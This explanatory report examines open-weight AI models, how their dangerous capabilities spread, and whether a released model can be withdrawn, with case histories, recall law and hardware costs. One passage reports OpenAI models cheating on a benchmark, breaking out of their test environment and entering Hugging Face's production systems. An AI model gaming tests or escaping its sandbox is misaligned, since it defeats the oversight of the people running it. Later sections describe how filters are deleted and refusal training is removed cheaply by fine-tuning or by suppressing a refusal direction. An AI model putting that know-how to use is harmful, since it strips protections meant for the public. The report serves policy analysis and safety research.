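# Open-weight AI models: how dangerous capabilities spread and whether a release can be undone

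## Open-weight models and the argument for restricting them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Well-known examples are Llama from Meta, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the parameters stay on computers under the developer's control, and customers send requests over the internet.

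People in the field have argued since at least 2019 about whether a developer should publish a model that could help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The argument intensified in Washington in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

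### Weights, and what people do with them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which hold much of what the model has learned. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts these billions or trillions of dials a little at a time until the model can predict what comes next. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The download takes up 1.56 terabytes (TechNews, *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營*, 2026) and would fit on a portable hard drive.

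Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights. The software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers, multiplying them by weights at every layer. The last layer produces a probability for each token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Kimi K3 has 93 layers but uses only some of its weights for each token, 104 billion according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, because the model contains 896 blocks of weights that Moonshot calls experts and each token goes through 16 of them.

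This process requires no contact with the developer, and running the model does not change or use up the weights. Anyone who has the file and the hardware has the entire model. Hardware is an obstacle for the largest models, since 1.56 terabytes of weights need the combined memory of many data-centre chips. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

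Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, which adjusts the model's weights and changes its behavior somewhat. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better discharge letters, and somebody else might use the same method to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the product of a very resource-intensive training process, but says others can then alter them "with minimal cost and effort".

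Distillation means sending a strong model many questions and training a second model to produce similar answers, so that the second model picks up some of the first one's abilities. This requires only the answers, not the weights, so it works on closed models too. In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier (the most capable models at a given time), though not level with it. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The companies behind *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from the same month, defend distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

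### From hosted service to open source

Developers have more than two options. The main ones, from least to most open, look like this:

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service only | Answers to their requests, through an app or a programming interface | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Weights for approved researchers | The weights, on condition of not passing them on | The first Llama (February 2023) |
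| Open weights, licence with conditions | The weights, with limits on some uses | Llama 2, Kimi K3 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, for almost any use | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss |
| Open source | The weights, the training code, and the training data or a detailed account of it | Apertus, from a Swiss consortium |

Journalists and companies often use "open source" for everything in the lower half of this table. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the code used in training and enough information about the data for others to recreate it. Few large models meet it. The difference matters mainly to people who want to know how a model was made, since published weights alone can leave its data and history opaque. The weights are enough for anyone who wants to use or alter the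 model, so Özcan and colleagues treat access to them as what governance has to address.

They also doubt that licence terms do much to prevent misuse. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and Chinese researchers allegedly used Llama for military purposes anyway.

A developer can offer one model in several forms at once. Amazon offers its Ergo model both as a hosted service on its own cloud and as a download from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Developers can also move a model from one form to the next over time, for example from vetted testers to a hosted service to downloadable weights. This is usually called staged release.

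### What a developer controls while it hosts the model

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, which gives the developer several chances to intervene. A filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise, say, questions about making nerve agents, can check the request before the model receives it. Another filter can check the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also monitor use over time, which helps catch people who split a harmful project into individually innocent-looking questions, and it can ban their accounts. When someone finds a way past these safeguards, the developer can update the filters or retrain the model, and every customer then uses the corrected version. If that fails, the developer can withdraw the model.

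Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, whether inside the weights or around them. A developer's safeguards around the weights don't work on a copy that runs on somebody else's machine. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the model's trained refusal of harmful requests, because the weights produce it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Amodei worries about increasingly capable open models partly because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can filter and monitor its own customers' requests, but a customer who dislikes the filters can switch hosts or download the weights.

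Control over closed models can also fail. Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems.

### A short history of open releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first, then larger ones in May and August, and watched for abuse in between. The full model followed in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was the first well-known staged release. OpenAI kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, private and sold access through a hosted service.

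Meta, by contrast, gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put a copy on a public file-sharing network. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for public download. Krywko credits Meta with helping to popularise open-weight language models, and for a while the company was their best-known advocate. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first closed model, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, though it has released open-weight models since.

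DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allows nearly any use. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it performed about as well as the closed reasoning model OpenAI was then selling. DeepSeek also released several smaller models distilled from R1. The release drew worldwide attention to Chinese developers, who had been publishing weights for some time. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models could run on a good laptop.

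Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models of the time, but beat the other models tested. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on the promised date, with a technical report and some of the software used in training.

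### Who publishes weights in late 2026, and why

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common scale on 3 December 2026 and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among those with open weights, about three months behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model was Ergo, whose weights Amazon had released two days earlier. Hedlin's September list of capable open models consists of Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, all Chinese. Developers outside China include Mistral in France and Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States.

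Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained to Krywko why Moonshot would give away a model that was so expensive to make. Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access after the weights are public, while other companies run the model on their own hardware and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone. This matters especially to Chinese developers because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. Moonshot itself says, in the release statement carried by 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, that it wants to speed up the spread of frontier AI and help research.

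Amazon's stated reason is demand from customers who want to run a model on their own machines or adapt it with their own data (Amazon, 2026). The company also sells the cloud service on which many of them will run Ergo, so it can earn money from a free model.

### The argument for restriction

The case against publishing the most capable models has six premises:

1. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication.
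2. Users can remove the safeguards of a model whose weights they have.
3. Open models reach dangerous capabilities soon after closed ones.
4. Their release adds serious harm that would not otherwise occur.
5. That harm outweighs what a restriction would cost.
6. Governments and developers can make a restriction work.

Therefore, developers should not release weights above some level of danger.

The conclusion applies only to models above a threshold, which the argument does not specify. If recall is impossible (nobody can make a released model unavailable again to those who have it or could get it), a developer who misjudges a model's danger cannot correct the mistake. If users can remove the safeguards, the developer has to judge the model by the most that a skilled user could get it to do, even if the model refuses harmful requests at release. The third premise concerns lag, the time an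 open model takes to reach a level that a closed one has already reached, and a short lag leaves little time to prepare.

The fourth premise is about marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. Damage that a criminal could have done anyway with a closed model or a search engine does not count towards it. The last two premises are needed to get from a claim about danger to a recommendation, since a restriction might do more harm than good, or might not work.

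Some people accept only some of these premises. Amodei accepts the first and most of the second, but rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category. Amodei would instead require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and use the results to judge whether open ones carry more risk.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue for restrictions more directly. They propose a tiered system in which developers release a model openly "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not happened, but think that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

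Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is among the most prominent opponents of restrictions. He wrote in July 2026 that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, and that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Fortune, 2026). He also backed the open letter against early restrictions, which grew from 25 signatories to 235 by the beginning of August. The signatories contend that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let a broad community of researchers find vulnerabilities and build safeguards.

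## Whether a released model can be withdrawn

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the directive required a licence before any foreign person could have the models, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called this "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

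The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor but trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a select group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

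Anthropic could withdraw, correct and restore the models because its users had only ever sent requests to them. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The free-market R Street Institute's *Model Panic* objects that the 18-day outage helped Chinese developers of open-weight alternatives and revealed a "kill switch" that will put foreign customers off American AI. This objection to using the switch assumes that it works.

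Anthropic also tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series, found them and produced the same demonstration of an exploit. Moonshot could have closed its hosted service for K2.7, but it had no way to disable copies on other people's machines.

### Six meanings of "recall"

A car recall works because the maker can trace most of the owners, and each car is a single object that can go back to a garage. Weights are files, and a developer seldom knows who has them. People who talk about recalling a model may have any of six measures in mind:

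| Measure | How it works | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a hosting site | The developer or the site deletes the files | New users who look in the usual place | Anyone with a copy, and users of other sites |
| Ending the licence | The developer declares that permission to use the model is over | Companies that fear a lawsuit | Anonymous users, and everyone if the licence is irrevocable |
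| Order from a court or regulator | An authority tells named parties to stop distributing or using the model | Developers, hosts and firms in its jurisdiction | Private copies and people abroad |
| Corrected version | The developer publishes new weights | Users who choose to switch | Users who prefer the old weights |
| Remote disabling | The developer sends a signal that stops the model | Customers of a hosted service | Everyone who runs their own copy |
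| Falling out of use | Users move to better models | Most users, eventually | Anyone for whom the old model is good enough |

Some licences cannot be ended at will, and ending one is only as effective as the threat of a lawsuit. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, makes its copyright permission irrevocable. Llama 2's licence let Meta end the agreement with anyone who broke its terms, and required them to delete the model once it ended. But Meta would first have had to identify them, and then perhaps sue in another country. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of the models people use to make sexual deepfakes, calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since an algorithm sets the numbers, not a human author.

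A developer cannot remotely disable released weights because they are a file of numbers, which cannot contact the developer or respond to a signal. The software that runs the model could check in with a server, but the user can edit that software or choose a different program. Stability AI shipped its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a filter against sexual images, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that a user can disable the filter by editing the code that runs the model. A developer could instead encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved machines. This would keep remote disabling possible, but outsiders could no longer freely inspect and modify the weights, so the model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

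Unlike the new filter on Fable 5, corrected open weights help only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the open-weight developer Z.ai.

Stable Diffusion is a rough test of whether users will switch to a safer version of a model. Stability AI trained the first versions, released from August 2022, on loosely filtered web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered adult content out of the training data. Users who wanted such content kept using the old weights. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 models tagged as sexually explicit that derived from the 1.x versions and 186 from 2.x. They acknowledge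 that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may explain part of the gap. Stability AI did not present version 2.0 as a recall of version 1, but the episode suggests that people whose use of a model prompts a safer replacement will not switch to it.

### What happened to the copies

Meta's first Llama model leaked in early March 2023. CyberScoop reported that somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and that the model was soon available through various torrents. In a torrent, everyone who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

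On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent a copyright notice (Meta, 2023) to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, claiming that a repository named llama-dl hosted the weights or helped people download them. GitHub applied the notice to the original and all the copies that other users had created from it, 403 repositories in total. One notice therefore dealt with hundreds of pages on a cooperative site, but it had no effect on the torrents. In June US senators were still asking Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how the company would respond to the model's "unrestrained availability" (US Senate, 2023). Meta made the question largely moot in July by releasing the more capable Llama 2 to the public.

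Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024. It deleted the model a few hours after release because the team had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the weights, and they re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". The missed test was routine, and nothing suggests that WizardLM-2 was unusually dangerous. But the case shows that deleting a model within hours can be too late, and a developer can hardly hope to notice a mistake sooner.

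Runway, which hosted the original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after its release. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, a database used to train the model. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn from distribution. Days before the removal, a Berkeley researcher asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

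Users put the model back on Hugging Face, the site it had been removed from. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive copy, and its maintainers describe the file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so a matching hash means that the copy is exact. Comfy-Org keeps the model for technical reasons such as testing old software. flishh offers another mirror in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Both maintainers posted their copies openly, and Hugging Face could have deleted both pages.

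In 2025 Microsoft withdrew a second model, this time because of actual misuse. On 25 August it released VibeVoice, which turns text into long recordings of realistic speech by up to four speakers. About ten days later it deleted the larger version of the model and took down the code. Microsoft wrote in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It had first promised to keep the repository disabled until "out-of-scope use is no longer possible", in an explanation preserved by a community package also called *VibeVoice* (2025). The maintainers of that package had backed up the code and weights on the day of the deletion, and two days later they announced unofficial software for fine-tuning the model. Microsoft had published the large version under the permissive MIT licence, according to another collection, *vibevoice-models*,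 so people who redistributed it could point to Microsoft's own permission.

The same thing happened in the summer of 2026 with Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image generator. A user called M-vdBerg downloaded it around 30 July, before Microsoft removed it from Hugging Face, and then published the copy with checksums, the original documentation and the original MIT licence. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks. This makes that copy easy to remove, but the offer does not bind anyone who has already downloaded it.

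In each of these cases, at least one working copy outlived the withdrawal. The cases are not a random sample, because journalists and archivists notice the models that people want, and a model that nobody saved would leave little trace. Many obscure models have probably disappeared for good. But the popular cases are the better guide to what would happen with a model capable enough to worry a government.

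### Ten survivors out of ten thousand

When a released model has been copied many times, some copies will probably survive even if each one is almost certain to be deleted. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a copy, and that each copy independently has a 0.999 chance of being deleted. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance that none survives would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. For even odds of eliminating every copy, each would need about a 0.99993 chance of being deleted.

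Ten thousand is an invented figure. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a tally based on Hugging Face data, lists 4.3 million downloads in thirty days for fifteen notable new releases. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, and many people delete a model after trying it, so the number of lasting copies must be far smaller. For a file as large as Kimi K3's, it may be in the hundreds. But people who took the trouble to store 1.56 terabytes may also be less willing to delete it. If there are 100 copies and each has a 0.9 chance of being deleted, an average of ten still survive, and the chance that none survives is about 0.00003.

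The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. Real copies share hosts, laws and owners with similar motives, and the result depends heavily on how. The following three situations all have the same average deletion rate, 99.9%, and the same expected number of survivors:

| Situation | Expected survivors | Chance that no copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate owners, each deleting with probability 0.999 | 10 | 0.00005 |
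| All 10,000 copies on one company's servers, which one command erases with probability 0.999 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 9,990 owners who always delete and 10 who never do | 10 | 0 |

The second row resembles a hosted model, or a model that spread only through one site before that site removed it. The third row is closer to a popular open-weight release, because people vary in their willingness to delete their copies. Universities and companies would mostly comply with a serious request, but a criminal group that planned to use the model would not, nor would an archivist who objected to deletion on principle.

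The calculation also leaves out copies made after a withdrawal. A single copy left on a torrent can become thousands again within days. Announcing a withdrawal can also prompt people to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, said it would ban models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. Its users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

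The Civitai ban still made a difference. 404 Media, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, called it a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Kamachee and colleagues argue that even measures that only make something harder to find or use reduce harm, because many people give up. That is a good reason to take models down, but takedowns help much less when one determined user is enough to cause the harm.

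### Laws that assume withdrawal is possible

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer's written safety protocol would also have had to state when it would use that ability. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

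Developers of open models feared that an early draft would make them responsible for shutting down copies on strangers' computers, which they had no means of doing. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it so that a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a model and stopping the copies and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. A company that had published its weights could therefore comply while other people's copies kept running. The amendment made the duty possible to fulfil, but it left the bill with no way to recall open weights. For copies outside the developer's control, the bill relied on precautions before release. The protocol also had to address the risk that somebody would modify the model to cause serious harm.

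The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

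The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products built on models, but not for the models themselves. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop further supply of a system, while recall is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a provider might satisfy them without reaching every copy. If the Commission applied them to an open-weight model by analogy, the developer could delete its pages, ask Hugging Face and the cloud companies to do the same, and notify the customers it knew of. These steps could have a considerable effect within the EU. But a request to the original developer doesn't bind someone who runs a mirror in another country, and downloaded copies would not be returned to the developer.

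Governments faced a similar problem with encryption software in the 1990s. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free email encryption program, in June 1991. US law classed strong encryption as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence, but copies of PGP soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated printed code differently from software. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. In 2000 the government largely exempted published encryption code from licensing. Its controls had affected what American companies sold abroad, but had not withdrawn PGP from public use.

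Like an open-weight model, PGP is a file that anyone can copy exactly, but it was far easier to use and to replace. It ran on the ordinary personal computers of the time, and a good programmer could have written an equivalent from published mathematics. A developer without a copy of Kimi K3's weights couldn't reconstruct them from a description of the model and would have to repeat something like the original training. Even with a copy, running the model takes powerful hardware.

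### Whether a surviving file is a usable capability

That need for hardware is the basis of the best objection to the first premise. A model does nothing until somebody runs it, so if only a few organisations can run it, a government might make it unavailable in practice while copies remain scattered around the world. For a related reason, Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune.

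The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how many bits are used to store each one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, a common precision for training, and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Moonshot's download is 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per weight, so the published version is already compact. The table shows the smallest number of Nvidia data-centre chips whose combined memory can hold the weights, both for the H100, which dates from 2022 and has 80 gigabytes, and for the newer B300, which has 288.

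| Precision | Memory for the weights | H100 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 70 | 20 |
| As published | 1.56 TB | 20 | 6 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |
| 2 bits | 0.7 TB | 9 | 3 |

Running the model takes more than this because the software also has to store intermediate results for every conversation. One server with eight B300 chips can run the published version. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a government agency, a large university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang could afford, but most individuals could not.

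Slower ways of running the model cost less. The 104 billion weights that Kimi K3 uses for each token take up about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory can read perhaps 500 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most nine or ten tokens a second without any specialised AI chip. That would be tolerable for one patient person asking questions. An agent that had to generate 50,000 tokens to work through a problem would need about an hour and a half, and somebody who wanted hundreds of agents to search for software flaws at once would still need a data centre.

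Compression lowers the requirement further. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which usually loses little accuracy at 4 bits and more below that. Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software that ran a 4-bit version of the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. A large model can also be distilled into a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with R1. The smaller model will be worse overall, but it may keep enough skill in one area to be useful for a narrow purpose. If a regulator later managed to restrict the large model, the compressed versions would remain.

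Hardware also tends to get cheaper, although not steadily. If the cost of running a given model halved every two and a half years, the equivalent of a $500,000 server today would cost about $31,000 in ten years. Demand from data centres has recently pushed memory prices up, so the timing is uncertain. Weights do not wear out, so somebody who cannot run a model now can store it until they can.

Few people need to own the hardware. Cloud companies rent out suitable servers by the hour, and many of them run popular open-weight models as a service, charging for each request. A user of such a service needs only a credit card. This weakens the objection about hardware as long as the hosts are willing to serve the model. But a regulator could order commercial hosts to stop serving a very large model, which would take it away from most of its casual users, who could not easily run it at home. Users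 who rented bare servers and loaded their own copy would be harder to detect.

The takedowns described above don't establish how well this would work, because they all involved models that could run on one well-equipped machine. Mage-Flow needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has. Nobody has yet tried to withdraw an open-weight model with trillions of parameters. An attempt would probably reduce the number of users much more than the LLaMA notices did, at least for a few years. The remaining users would disproportionately be those with money, skill and a reason to hide what they were doing. That group includes states and organised criminals, and the argument for restriction is largely about them.

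The first premise therefore holds almost without exception for files and less strictly for access. Zhang (2026) concludes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer should specify before release which attackers it has in mind, including their skills, money, infrastructure and available time, and test the model against them. The hardware figures are one reason to take this advice seriously, because a test that assumes a lone amateur with a laptop would understate what a group with a rented server could do with the same file. The group's costs may also fall after the test.

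### Whether old models stop mattering

Even if people can still run copies of a released model, the danger might fade. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to attackers while defenders have nothing comparable. Once defenders have used equally good or better models to find and fix the same flaws, attackers using the old model have fewer targets. On this view, developers don't need to recall anything, provided that defences improve faster than the old weights spread.

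This is plausible for cyberattacks, but incomplete. A patch protects only the systems whose owners install it, and hospitals, factories and small firms often run software that is years out of date. An old model can still exploit weaknesses in that software long after a fix exists. New software also contains new flaws, some of which are similar enough to earlier ones for an old model to recognise. Users can also make the model more capable after its release by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools.

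Other harms depend even less on how a model compares with the newest ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several generations behind, and most people who want good pictures now use newer models. But it can still produce the abusive images that led Thiel to call for its withdrawal, and no software update can protect the people depicted. Biology is a harder case. If a model could reliably guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, its instructions would remain just as accurate after a better model came out. The threat would shrink only as vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on synthetic DNA orders improved. Some of those defences take years to build, and a developer that had already published the weights could do little to delay misuse in the meantime.

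## How released models can be altered

Anyone with a copy of a released model can also change it. The second premise of the argument for restriction is that users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The evidence for this is very strong for the safeguards that most developers rely on today. It is harder to say how capable a model becomes once a skilled person has removed its safeguards and tried to improve it, and developers have to answer that question before release.

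### Filters and monitoring

A filter is a program, separate from the model's weights, that scores each request or answer. People who run the model themselves can delete the code that calls the filter, as users of Stable Diffusion could, and the model will work as before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out that monitoring and account bans require control over access to the model. Developers don't have that control over someone who runs a private copy.

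Some developers publish filters that operators can install alongside a model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A school that runs its own chatbot has good reason to install such a filter, because its pupils don't control the machine. But someone who runs a model on their own machine to get harmful answers will leave the filter out.

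### What refusal training changes

A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but they are a thin layer on top of what it has learned. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. In a much shorter later stage, the developer teaches it how to behave, partly with examples of refusing dangerous requests. After this training, the model is far more likely to answer a question about making a nerve agent with "I can't help with that" than with a recipe.

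Training a model to refuse dangerous chemistry requests puts little pressure on it to lose the underlying knowledge, because it needs some of that knowledge to recognise those requests and some to answer legitimate questions about pesticides. Jailbreaks are the simplest evidence that the knowledge survives. When a user rewords a request that the model refused, the same weights can produce an accurate answer, which must have come from something the model had already learned.

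In fine-tuning experiments, a model may stop refusing after a short training run on a small set of examples, and give detailed answers on subjects that the examples never covered. It must have learned those subjects before fine-tuning. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one simple feature of their internal calculations. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the models mostly stopped refusing, with little effect on their other abilities.

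Removing a model's knowledge is much harder. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to delete or substantially change what a model has learned, so some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

### What removal costs, and who pays

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they removed the refusals of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. The altered model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of doing this at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a much stronger model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in 2026. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that altering a released model takes little expertise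 or money.

Even these figures overstate the obstacle, because only one person has to pay. If somebody spends $1,200 on altering a model and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $1.20 each, and none of the 1,000 needs to know anything about training. A safeguard that cost $100,000 to remove would stop nearly every individual user, but it would protect very little if one company or group of enthusiasts spent the money and published the altered weights. A safeguard's protection therefore depends on how much effort the most capable person willing to share the result will make.

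Many people are willing to remove a model's safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about his research at MIT, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The count is rough because he searched the site for two labels that the makers of such models commonly use. It probably includes the same altered model several times, in different sizes and compressed formats, and it misses models that carry neither label or are on other sites. It also doesn't show why people want these models, and some users are novelists or security researchers who are tired of refusals to harmless requests. Still, the count shows that a person who wants a model without safeguards can usually find one already made.

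People can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. The share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A plausible explanation is that training a model on examples that always answer the request makes it more likely to answer any request. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters could therefore end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests, and would not find out unless it repeated the safety tests.

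Qi and colleagues got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. Closed models share this weakness whenever the developer lets customers train them, but the developer can inspect the customers' data, test the resulting model or shut down the service. Several parties may train an open-weight model in turn, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to establish who is accountable for the final version.

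### Tests of models as shipped

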